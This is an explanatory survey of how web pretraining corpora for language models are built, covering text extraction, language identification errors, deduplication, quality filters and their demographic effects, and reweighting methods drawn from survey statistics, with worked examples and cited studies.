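After a crawler saves accurate text, processing can still garble it, label it with the wrong language or leave it out of the corpus. Surveys face a similar risk when a coder assigns an occupation code to an answer such as "I look after the ovens at a bakery". *Measuring and detecting errors in occupational coding* checked the coding of Dutch answers to a European survey of older people by classifying the job descriptions again with a second program. Even when jobs were sorted into at most ten broad groups, the two sets of codes differed for 28 percent of last jobs and 30 percent of current ones.

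### Separating the text from the page

An extractor picks out the main text from a page's HTML. jusText, an older program that some dataset builders still use, splits the page into blocks and checks each block's length and its share of links and of common words such as "the". It keeps long paragraphs full of common words and drops short rows of links. These rules suit newspaper articles, but they can discard a bus timetable because it has hardly any common words.

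Trafilatura has broader rules meant to also keep lists, tables and readers' comments. Resiliparse applies simple rules to HTML tags and is designed mainly for speed. Builders can also skip extraction and use Common Crawl's plain text, as Google did for C4, but that text still contains many menus. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on Common Crawl's text and on Trafilatura's, and the model trained on Trafilatura's text did clearly better.

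Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran all three extractors on the same pages, then applied the filters and deduplication used for the English corpus DCLM to each output. Of the pages that survived in any version, only 39 percent survived in more than one. One likely reason is that the filters judge the extracted text, so a page can be rejected because an extractor left its menu in. The choice of extractor therefore also affects which sites enter the corpus. For 27 percent of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for at least 60 percent of those pages.

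They then trained models with 7 billion parameters. The last three columns come from separate experiments. For the tests on tables and code, they added web pages containing tables or code to the training text, processed with the extractor in question:

| Extractor | Tokens kept (billions) | General tests | Questions about tables | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 193 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 25.0 |
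| Trafilatura | 135 | 41.9 | 3.7 | 24.0 |
| jusText | 124 | 41.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 |

The differences on the general tests are probably noise, since repeated runs of a smaller model varied by about as much. The differences on tables are too large to be noise. jusText usually drops tables, and Trafilatura rebuilds them but can lose the cells' contents. Resiliparse keeps the cells, separated by spaces, though it sometimes merges columns. A model trained without the extra table pages scored 1.1, so adding jusText's version of those pages barely improved the score.

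On code, a model trained on the extra pages as extracted by jusText scored lower than a model trained without them, which scored 22.5. Trafilatura keeps some code but can delete the line breaks and indentation that Python needs to run. These scores come from models that had already trained on 2 trillion tokens. When Li, Gardner and colleagues trained models from scratch, the extra code pages didn't help with any extractor.

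Builders can combine extractors. The same researchers pooled the pages that survived under any of the three, with a looser quality threshold for two of them, and got 71 percent more tokens than from Resiliparse alone, at similar scores on general tests. Some of the extra tokens came from near copies, and removing those reduced the gain to at most 58 percent.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, trained a small language model to extract text by labeling each block of a page as main text or not. Because it only picks from blocks already on the page, it can't invent text. They compared it with Trafilatura on 7,887 pages annotated by people, scoring similarity to the correct version from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.91 for code and 0.94 for formulas, while Trafilatura scored 0.13 and 0.61. They built both the extractor and the test, so another team's test might give a smaller gap. The difference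 was much smaller when they trained models on the two versions of a corpus. Those trained on the new extractor's version averaged 50.8 percent over 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7 percent for Trafilatura's.

Because running even a small model on every page would cost too much, Ma and colleagues group pages built from the same template, run the model on one page per group and turn its decisions into rules for the others. They estimate that 300 billion documents form about 1.2 billion groups, an average of 250 pages each. A mistake on the chosen page then spreads to the whole group, much as one badly trained interviewer affects every interview they conduct.

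### Why rare languages get the wrong pages

Most language identifiers count n-grams, which are short runs of characters. They learn from labelled text how common each n-gram is in each language. Frequent "sch" and "ung", for example, suggest German. For a new text, they add up the evidence from its n-grams and pick the language with the highest score.

Suppose that a language fills one page in 100,000. A classifier recognises 95 percent of its pages (the recall) and wrongly gives the same label to 0.1 percent of all other pages (the false-positive rate). Out of 10 million pages, 100 are in the language, and the classifier finds 95 of them. It also mislabels about 10,000 others, so only 0.9 percent of the pages it labels as that language are correct. That percentage is the classifier's precision. If x is the language's share of the web, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

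precision = x·r / (x·r + (1 − x)·f)

In a test where half the pages are in the language, the same classifier has a precision of 99.9 percent. On the web, it would need a false-positive rate of about one in a million for nine in ten of the pages it labels as that language to be correct. *What Language is This?* (2026) reports average false-positive rates of 27 in a million for fastText, a widely used classifier, and 20 in a million for its own classifier. If those rates and a recall of 95 percent held on the web, about a quarter of the pages fastText labelled as our rare language would be correct, compared with about a third for the paper's classifier.

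In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) ran a classifier for 224 languages on about 100 billion web documents at Google. Its median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 97 out of 100 on test sentences. But when people checked the text it had collected from the web, they found that for many of the rarer languages, only around 5 percent was in the right language.

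The false positives followed patterns. Half of the text labelled Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, was English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because "ess", "sa" and similar letter sequences are common in Oromo. Most of the text labelled Chechen was Russian with spaces between the letters. The classifier could recognise Kazakh and Kyrgyz only in Cyrillic script, so it labelled them as Uyghur when they were written in Arabic script. Caswell and colleagues raised the median precision from 5.5 to 71.2 percent with a more powerful type of classifier, and released lists of typical words that builders can use to check the labels.

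Published corpora had the same problem. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) reports an audit in which 51 volunteers checked about 100 lines from each of 205 language-specific corpora. Fifteen of these samples contained no correct sentences. In mC4, 16.0 percent of sentences were in the wrong language when all languages were weighted equally, but only 2.3 percent when they were weighted by size. A builder who checks a random sample of the whole corpus will find an error rate close to the lower figure, even though the errors mostly affect speakers of small languages. The volunteers concentrated on the smallest corpora, so neither figure describes mC4 as a whole.

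Dataset builders have since tried to correct these errors. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) flagged documents that contained none of the words typical of their assigned language. In about a third of some 1,900 languages, more than 10 percent of documents were flagged, and the builders removed them unless the web address suggested that the label was right. This filter can't recover the kinds of text that the classifier fails to recognise. For many rare languages, the Bible is the only clean text available for training classifiers, so they are best at finding more scripture. In 70 percent of FineWeb2's combinations of language and script, over half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

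The best recent evidence on language identification in web text is *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset contains 373,230 lines from web crawls in 109 language varieties, labelled by more than 80 people. GlotLID, the classifier behind FineWeb2, has an F1 score of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on these lines, counting only languages it covers. The two tests include different languages, which may explain part of the drop. CLD2, an older Google classifier, scored highest on the web text at 79.3, but it covers only 68 of the languages, while GlotLID covers 96.

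The real scores could be even lower. Annotators can't search the whole web for a language found on one page in 100,000, so Ortiz Suarez and colleagues gave them pages that existing classifiers had already identified as being in that language. The test, like the corpora, therefore leaves out pages that every classifier misses.

### When ten copies become one

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing fingerprints. For near copies, many builders use MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder published in 1997. The sentences "the council will meet on Monday evening" and "the council will meet on Tuesday evening" each contain five runs of three words. They share three of the seven different runs, so their similarity is 3/7.

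MinHash puts the seven runs in a random order and records which comes first in each sentence. The two sentences get the same result only if the first of all seven is one of the three they share, which has a probability of 3/7. Over many random orders, the fraction of matching results estimates the similarity. The software can store these results instead of comparing every pair of texts word by word.

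For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues used runs of five words and 112 random orders, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as copies if all eight results match in at least one group. If s is their similarity, the probability of this is:

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

The chance that the software treats two texts as copies is 1.6 percent at a similarity of 3/7, 56 percent at 0.7 and 92 percent at 0.8. Two 100-word notices that differ only in the day of the meeting, in the middle of the text, share 91 of their 101 distinct five-word runs. The software will almost certainly delete one of them, even though the day was the only new information in it. Yet the software will miss an advertisement that someone has reworded throughout. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) adds that what counts as a copy depends on the model, because a capable model learns much the same thing from two texts with the same meaning.

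Even when the matching is perfect, deduplication changes the weights of what remains. If ten of 100 pages carry the same story, deduplication leaves one page of 91, which cuts the story's share from 10 percent to 1.1 percent. *BaichuanSEED* (2024) calls deduplication "the first step of reweighting". Builders want this effect for spam, but for a news story it also hides how widely the story circulated. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) warns that heavy deduplication may discard useful information of this kind, and *SoftDedup* (2024) proposes giving copies less weight instead of deleting them.

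### Within one crawl or across all of them?

Penedo and colleagues first removed near copies across all 96 crawls they had, starting with the newest. This deleted up to 90 percent of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but a model trained on a sample of them was hardly better than one trained without deduplication. To find out why, they took a crawl from 2013 and trained one model on the 31 billion tokens they had kept and another on 171 billion they had deleted, after removing copies within the deleted set. The model trained on the deleted text was better, and the kept text had more advertisements and lists of keywords.

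When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated within each crawl instead of across all crawls, they kept 20 trillion tokens and got better models. The change in how much each page counts can explain this. Suppose a good page stays online for years and appears in 40 crawls, while a junk page appears in one. Before deduplication, the good page counts 40 times as much as the junk page. Deduplicating across all crawls makes them count equally, while deduplicating within each crawl leaves the ratio at 40 to 1.

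When deduplication is done separately within each crawl, a page's weight depends on how many crawls included it. That number depends partly on how long the page stayed online and partly on Common Crawl's ranking, which leads the crawler to revisit some pages in almost every crawl. This method therefore preserves some of the crawler's selection error, and it apparently helps because well-linked, lasting pages tend to be better than junk.

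Later work removes duplicates but records how many there were. For FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all crawls and kept a count of each document's copies. Their quality filters rejected the most text among documents with a single copy and among those with very many. They therefore repeated documents from the groups in between, up to ten times, and the resulting models improved. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, also stores a weight that rises with the number of copies, capped to limit spam.

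Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, cut DCLM down to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a model on each result:

| Method | Average score on 22 tests |
|---|---|
| Keep or drop whole groups of copies | 34.1 |
| Remove all near copies, then sample at random | 41.7 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 |
| Keep one copy of documents that rank high on both quality and number of copies | 46.1 |

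Keeping groups of copies together produced the worst model, so repetition does harm. But random sampling, which leaves few copies and favours documents that had many, produced a better model than removing all near copies first. In this corpus, the number of copies is a sign of quality, and a builder can use it to select documents without training on the copies. The corpus had already passed a strict quality filter, so favouring documents with many copies might select spam in raw web text.

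Sometimes the weights depend on how builders divide the work among computers. To remove repeated passages, builders often split a corpus into N parts and search each part separately. In a simplified model by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a passage survives only in parts that contain it exactly once. If it occurs C times in the whole corpus, the expected share of copies that survive is:

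(1 − 1/N)^(C − 1)

If a passage has 20 copies and the corpus is split into 10 parts for deduplication, about 2.7 copies survive on average. If the corpus is split into 100 parts, about 16.5 survive. Using more computers and splitting the corpus into more parts therefore changes the model's training data. Wang and colleagues instead count copies across the whole corpus and use a rule to set how many to keep. The rule keeps a smaller share of the copies when a passage is long or very common.

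Builders also have to choose which copy of a duplicated page to keep. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes keeping the newest, which left less than 20 percent of the pages collected around 2020. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the same choice for near copies. Keeping the newest copy makes old text look recent, so anyone who uses crawl dates to study how writing changed over time will count an article from 2015 under the last year the crawler found it.

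### What two pipelines can show

Sturgis reports in *The Effect of Coding Error on Time Use Surveys Estimates* that five coders classified the activities in the same 40 diaries to test the coding for the 2000 UK Time Use Survey. *Classifying Open-Ended Reports* (2016) similarly analyses American job descriptions that more than one coder had classified.

Suppose two coders each get 10 percent of their yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 percent of cases, and a survey office can calculate the 10 percent error rate from that figure. Now suppose both coders make the same mistake on 5 percent of the answers because they follow the same rule of thumb about job titles, and err independently on the rest as before. Disagreement falls to 17 percent. If the office still assumes that all errors are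 independent, it estimates an error rate of 9.4 percent, but the true rate is 14.5 percent.

Labels can also disagree because the categories overlap. In CommonLID, several people labelled 67,625 of the lines collected before the final cleaning, and their labels differed on 3.2 percent. More than half of these disagreements were between labels for Arabic, such as Egyptian and Modern Standard Arabic, where both labels can be correct for the same line.

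Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, report that other language identifiers disagreed with FineWeb2's label on 3.12 percent of the 26.5 million documents in its Slovak part. They examined three simple warning signs: disagreement between identifiers, a low confidence score, and many near copies. One sign alone flagged every document in two groups that contained Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak text. But the largest problem was a network of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, 5.3 percent of the corpus, and no single sign flagged more than 13 percent of it. Checking a page's language with a second identifier does little to catch junk written in fluent Slovak.

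Extractors disagree far more. In Li, Gardner and colleagues' comparison of three extractors, 61 percent of the pages that survived at least one pipeline survived only one. For any fixed purpose, a page either belongs in the corpus or doesn't, so at least one pipeline must be wrong about each of these pages. The general tests can't show which pipeline is wrong, because models trained on the three versions scored about the same. People could judge a sample of the disputed pages against a stated purpose, which would take less work than checking the whole corpus, but they would still miss any good page that all three pipelines discarded.

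## Whose text do quality filters remove, and can weighting restore it?

A quality filter may delete a page even if it reached the corpus builder intact, is in the right language and has no duplicates. Builders seldom state a target population, but every filter implies one through the kinds of text it keeps.

### How a filter decides

The crudest filters match single words. Google's C4 leaves out every document that contains any word on a public list of "bad" words, which includes "sex". *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, reports that the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. The word filter removed 7.6 percent of the documents that had passed C4's other filters, but 21 percent of the tokens, because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the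 kept ones about 430.

Other filters apply rules about form. C4 also drops lines that don't end in a punctuation mark and documents with fewer than five sentences, which removes menus but also many poems. The rules for Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, set limits on length, repetition and symbols, and require some common English words. Such rules are hard to apply to other languages. Thai has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces can treat a whole sentence as one long word. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a corpus in more than 1,000 languages, reports that a lack of cleaning tools is a considerable problem for some of these languages, including those without clear word boundaries.

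Many pipelines add a classifier. The builder collects reference texts that count as good, such as Wikipedia articles, and trains a model to tell them from random web pages. The model then scores every page by how much it looks like a reference text, and the builder keeps the highest-scoring pages. If the model trained on equal numbers of both and learned perfectly, a page's score would be:

score = r / (r + 1)

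Here r is how common that kind of page is among the reference texts, divided by how common it is among random pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that ranking pages by this ratio does not reproduce the reference texts' proportions. Suppose the web has three kinds of page and the builder keeps the top 10 percent:

| Kind of page | Share of reference texts | Share of random pages | r | Share of filtered corpus |
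|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 60% | 20% | 3 | 20% |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 32% | 8% | 4 | 80% |
| Forum posts | 8% | 72% | 0.11 | 0% |

News makes up most of the reference texts but only a fifth of the filtered corpus. The filter removes all forum posts, although the builder had included some as examples of good writing.

Nait Saada and colleagues saw a similar mismatch when they trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, mostly rose with stricter selection. But for two of the reference sets, models trained on strict selections predicted the reference texts worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

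### What the reference texts imply

For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered Common Crawl with a classifier whose reference texts were Wikipedia, books, and web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites 2016 figures showing that 71 percent of Reddit's users were male and 59 percent were aged 18 to 29. It also reports that 1 percent of the domains in a public copy of the Reddit collection supplied 75 percent of its documents. A filter trained on these pages selects partly for writing that resembles what Reddit's users liked, though nobody chose those users to represent writers or readers of English.

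Newer filters use different references. The classifier for the English corpus DCLM was trained on answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, and on OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and replies. For FineWeb-Edu, a language model graded pages by educational value, so the wording of the model's instructions set the standard instead of reference texts.

*Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, describes a similar filter. Meta's Llama 3.1 rated documents as low, medium or high quality, using criteria such as factual accuracy, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. Of 1,462 documents that Llama had rated low, the smaller model rated 77, or 5 percent, as high. This kind of processing error is easier to measure than errors in Llama's own ratings.

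### Audits from 2021 to 2024

Dodge and colleagues made a version of C4 without applying the blocklist, which let them examine what the list had removed. They sorted a random 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

They then labelled documents by variety of English, using a classifier trained on American tweets and census data for the places the tweets came from. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the documents labelled African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned English.

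These labels are unreliable. In *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025), three native speakers of African American English judged 1,054 C4 texts that the same classifier had labeled as that variety. They found features of it in 45 percent of the texts where the classifier was least confident, and in only 23 percent of those where it was most confident. Many of the texts without such features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Language identifiers have the same problem with rare languages, where false positives outnumber correct identifications. The 42 percent figure therefore covers a mixed group of texts, and the rate for genuine African American English could be higher or lower.

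Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. They could look up the schools' locations, so they did not have to guess who had written the articles. In a regression on 968 of the schools, articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, though each effect was modest. With other factors held constant, a doubling of local home values was associated with a score 1 percentage point higher, as was a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. All the factors together explained 14 percent of the variation between schools.

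An article's subject affected its score far more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter also did not favour accurate writing. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites had much the same distribution of scores, so the filter would not have undone the shift towards unreliable news that can occur when sites refuse crawlers.

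Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, took one random page from each of 10.3 million websites and paired it with what the site's owner had written on its "about" page. They ran ten quality and language filters on the pages. Gopher's rules removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent of pages from legal sites. Among individuals, the rules removed 42 percent of jewellery designers' pages and 16 percent of counsellors'. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26 percent for Northern Europe to 31 percent for Eastern Asia.

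By the odds formula for filters, if a crawl had equal numbers of fashion and legal pages, fashion would make up 40 percent of those that remained after filtering. Lucy and colleagues found that pages from heavily filtered groups included many product lists that had probably relied on pictures. Even if a text corpus keeps such pages, it loses much of what they convey.

### Filters in 2025 and 2026

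The 2026 review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* still relies on these older audits to describe whom quality filters exclude. Deas and colleagues tested more recent filters on 235,490 texts labelled African American English and as many labelled White Mainstream English, all from the lightly filtered collection RedPajama-v2. Of 16 filters, 13 gave the African American English texts lower scores on average.

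Some of this difference may have causes other than dialect. The African American English texts were about a third shorter, and the labels came from the unreliable classifier, so short lists of rappers' names could have lowered the average. On texts from known sources, 11 of the 16 filters scored transcripts of real conversations above both song lyrics and tweets. But people rarely put such transcripts on the web, so filters have few to keep.

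*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English models and tested the harmful-text filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but also left groups vulnerable to discrimination less well represented in the data.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four such filters, including C4's blocklist, on sentences from a 2024 crawl. The blocklist flagged 76.8 percent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. It also flagged 61.4 percent of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3 percent of those that mentioned men.

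These rates cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show how often the blocklist removes mentions of each group. Suppose the filters together flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about group A and 100 of 1,000 about group B, and the blocklist flags 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100. Its rate is higher for A (80 percent) than for B (50 percent), but it removes about six times as many sentences about B.

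Two linguistics students also judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those a filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues had deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure probably overstates how often the filters are wrong.

In multilingual corpora, a filter can also change the balance between languages. Ostendorff found that the DCLM classifier scores non-English hosts above English ones, while one of Nvidia's Nemotron classifiers does the reverse. Applying a single cut-off to all languages would leave less English with DCLM's classifier and more with Nemotron's. Taking the highest-scoring tenth of each language separately avoids this, much as a survey institute sets a separate sample size for each region.

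Even then, the classifier determines which writing is kept within each language. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) gives the example of a French school essay on poetry. A classifier trained only on French gave it a low score, while one trained on many languages gave it a high score, apparently because of academic markers such as "Introduction" and "Thèse".

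A quality filter can have high accuracy and still be useless. If 5 texts in 100 are good, a classifier that rejects everything is 95 percent accurate. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes work on an Arabic model, reports that two trial classifiers had high accuracy but did not correctly identify any good texts.

### Why developers filter anyway

Developers filter training data because doing so produces better models for the same amount of computing. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They used a language model to translate about 5 million web documents from 100 languages into English, and scored the translations with FineWeb-Edu's classifier. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from the untranslated text, so that it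 could filter the other languages directly.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages. One model got text that had passed only simple rules and deduplication. The other got the tenth of each language with the highest educational scores:

| Test | Simple rules only | Best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| School science, English (ARC) | 38.8 | 49.0 |
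| School science, other languages | 25.9 | 29.4 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| Academic subjects, many languages | 27.4 | 29.9 |
| Regional knowledge (INCLUDE) | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Likely continuations of a scene (HellaSwag) | 54.3 | 54.7 |
| Average of nine tests | 38.5 | 41.4 |

A gain of 2.9 points without extra training is a good reason to filter. In models with 8 billion parameters, the same filter added 0.3 points and one based on DCLM's classifier added 0.6. These gains can't be compared with the 2.9 points, because the larger models were trained on the filtered text only for their last 63 billion tokens, after 9.5 trillion others. Sabolčec and colleagues also report that in earlier work on English, filtering let models match the unfiltered baseline with as little as a tenth of the tokens.

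The three science tests account for about three quarters of the total gain at 1 billion parameters, which is unsurprising for a filter that selects educational pages. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best ARC-Easy scores by using ARC-Easy itself as the reference texts. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* likewise reports that FineWeb-Edu shares the most passages with three common tests among the four corpora compared, though the answers had not leaked.

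The tests can detect little of what filters remove. Deas and colleagues note that the tests are unlikely to include African American English. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) compares web corpora with tests of cultural knowledge and finds that 21 percent of its combinations of region and topic have no test, although the corpora have text on all of them. A builder who chooses filters by test scores would see no drop in scores from deleting that text.

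Sabolčec and colleagues tested cultural knowledge with CulturalBench. A model trained on text selected by a filter that had learned from many languages scored 61.6 percent, compared with 59.3 percent when the filter had learned only from English. They trained no model on unfiltered text for this comparison, so it can't show how much filtering itself lowers the score.

Builders can also set the same classifiers to remove fewer pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes using DCLM's classifier on openly licensed text with an extremely low threshold, to remove only noisy pages. A low threshold keeps more ordinary writing but gives up some of the gain on science questions.

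### Weighting to known totals

To correct a survey sample by poststratification, statisticians need the population total for every group, including combined groups such as women under 40. Often they know only the separate totals, or margins, such as that half of adults are women and that 40 percent are under 40. They can then use raking, which adjusts the weights to match each known total in turn and repeats until the sample matches all of them. Eckman and colleagues describe raking in their course as matching the sample's margins to the population's.

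Suppose that 100 people answer the French survey:

| Group | Respondents | After matching sex | After matching age | After repeating both steps until they settle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 10 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 17.0 |
| Women 40 and over | 50 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| Men under 40 | 10 | 12.5 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| Men 40 and over | 30 | 37.5 | 28.4 | 27.0 |

Matching the ages throws off the match on sex, since women now make up 47.6 percent. Repeating the two adjustments, a method called raking, makes both totals match. Raking can't correct a difference that neither total captures, such as some people being more reluctant to discuss privacy than others of the same age and sex.

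Raking a corpus would require totals for pages or words, which nobody has for the web. Using numbers of speakers instead would assume that a corpus should represent speakers, which is disputed.

### How builders weight a corpus

Corpus builders do use weights, but they usually set the totals themselves. For languages, a common method is temperature sampling. If p is a language's share of the available text, its share of the training text is proportional to:

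p^(1/T)

A temperature T of 1 leaves each language's share of the data unchanged, and raising T moves the shares towards equality. The multilingual models XLM-R and mT5 were trained with an exponent of 0.3, which corresponds to a temperature of about 3.3. The method's target is a compromise between the web's proportions and equal shares, and no population has those proportions. Sabolčec and colleagues kept the languages in their original proportions, so their target balance between languages is that of the corpus they started from.

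Importance resampling takes its totals from a set of reference texts. It uses the same ratio r as a quality filter, but weights pages by r instead of removing those below a cut-off. In the example with three kinds of page, news gets a weight of 3, encyclopaedia articles 4 and forum posts 0.11. The weighted corpus is then 60 percent news, 32 percent encyclopaedia articles and 8 percent forum posts, the same mix as the reference texts.

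Builders have to estimate the ratio. Nait Saada and colleagues describe one method, CRISP, which sorts the corpus into clusters of similar documents and weights each cluster to match its share of the reference set. They found that models trained on importance-sampled data predict the reference texts better than models trained on filtered data, but do not improve as much on tests. Builders who choose filtering for its test scores are therefore prioritizing test performance over matching the population that the reference texts come from.

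Other methods learn the mixture weights from small training runs. DoReMi trains a small model on a default mixture, then trains a second one, giving more weight to the sources that the second model predicts worst compared with the first. The aim is to keep the model from falling far behind on any source, so the result depends on how the builder divides the corpus into sources. If all African languages form one source, for example, the method can't detect that the model is falling behind on Yoruba specifically.

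RegMix trains many small models on different data mixtures, fits a formula that predicts their results from the mixture weights, and picks the mixture with the best predicted result. The builder chooses the text or test used to judge the small models. If the builder chooses English web pages, RegMix will add Yoruba text only to the extent that it helps a model predict those pages.

### What the weights cost

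Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. If n independent documents each have a variance of σ², their weighted mean has a variance of σ²Σw²/(Σw)². Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff, the variance of an unweighted mean of n_eff documents, gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose a corpus has 950 English documents and 50 Yoruba ones, and the builder wants each language to count for half. Each English document then gets a weight of 500/950, or 0.526, and each Yoruba document a weight of 10. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 5,263, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/5,263, or 190.

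Temperature sampling allows less extreme weights:

| Exponent (1/T) | Yoruba share | Average uses of each Yoruba document per 1,000 documents drawn | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 18.7% | 3.7 | 718 |
| 0.3 | 29.2% | 5.8 | 447 |
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 190 |

Weighting can be worth the loss of precision. Suppose that 60 percent of English documents and 20 percent of Yoruba documents are formal. If the target gives the two languages equal shares, 40 percent of its documents are formal. The unweighted corpus gives 58 percent, which is 18 points too high. The weighted estimate is right on average, with a standard error of about 3 points.

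The effective sample size describes an average over both languages. For a question about Yoruba alone, the sample is 50 documents whatever their weight. In training, a weight of 10 means the model processes the same 50 documents ten times as often. Repeating them adds no new Yoruba words or facts, and the model may begin to memorise them. A language model also makes separate predictions for Yoruba and English, so an effective sample size of 190 does not mean it learns only as much English as it would from 190 documents.

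Weighting cannot restore a group with no documents in the data, whether a crawler had no chance of fetching its pages or a filter removed them all. A filter with a fixed cut-off removes a whole group whenever all of its pages score below that cut-off. Some builders have instead used scores to set each page's chance of being kept. Lucy and colleagues list GPT-3 and the Pile, EleutherAI's collection, as examples.

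If a builder keeps one in 50 low-scoring pages at random and records that chance, anyone can later give each of those pages a weight of 50, as survey statisticians do with inclusion probabilities. This may still leave too little text in a small language, because the builder would keep only two of every 100 low-scoring Yoruba pages on average. The builder could give pages in rare languages a higher chance of being kept, just as survey institutes oversample small groups.

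## Do errors in the corpus reach the model?

A survey estimate is calculated directly from the weighted sample, so if that sample has 5 percentage points too many students, the estimated share of students is 5 points too high. But several steps lie between a language model's corpus and the text it writes, and they can shrink an error in the corpus, enlarge it or add a new, larger one.

### From corpus to output

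In the earlier spelling example, half of the web's pages write "colour", but training pushes a model's probability of writing it towards 25 percent, the share in the crawl. A small model, or one trained only briefly, may end up with a different probability. Post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations and from ratings of its answers, can then change the probability again.

The spelling also depends on how the software that runs the model picks each token. If it always picks the most likely one, the model writes "color" every time. Often it instead draws at random after adjusting the probabilities with a temperature. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the chance of "colour" falls from 25 percent to 0.25² / (0.25² + 0.75²), or 10 percent. The shortfall in British spelling therefore grows from 25 points in the corpus to 40 in the output.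 A user who asks for British spelling will still get it almost every time.

These steps extend the list of survey errors past the corpus:

total error = corpus error + learning error + post-training error + error from prompting and sampling

Each term is the change in the share at that step. If the share of "colour" is 50 percent on the web, 25 in the corpus, 30 after pretraining, 20 after post-training and 6 in the output, the terms are −25, +5, −10 and −14, which sum to −44. The terms don't show how much correcting the corpus would improve the output, because every later step would then start from a different share. Measuring that requires changing the corpus and retraining the model, which is expensive, so much of the evidence instead compares what models get right with what their corpora contain.

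### Facts that few pages mention

If missing pages matter, a model should do worst on facts that few documents mention. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues tested this with trivia questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). For a question about where the poet Dante was born, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when its corpus had about 10 matching documents, and more than 55 percent when it had about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 matching documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

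Questions about much-discussed subjects might simply be easier. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models with people, who did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But those people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the comparison can't rule out that common answers are easier to guess. For example, a model that has learned nothing about an Italian poet will sometimes answer a question about the poet correctly by guessing a famous Italian city.

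The researchers therefore trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 twice. The second time, they left out the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had only ever had a few. The second model also trained for fewer steps, but they report that this made it only slightly worse overall. The experiment is good evidence that removing documents about a fact makes a model less likely to learn it.

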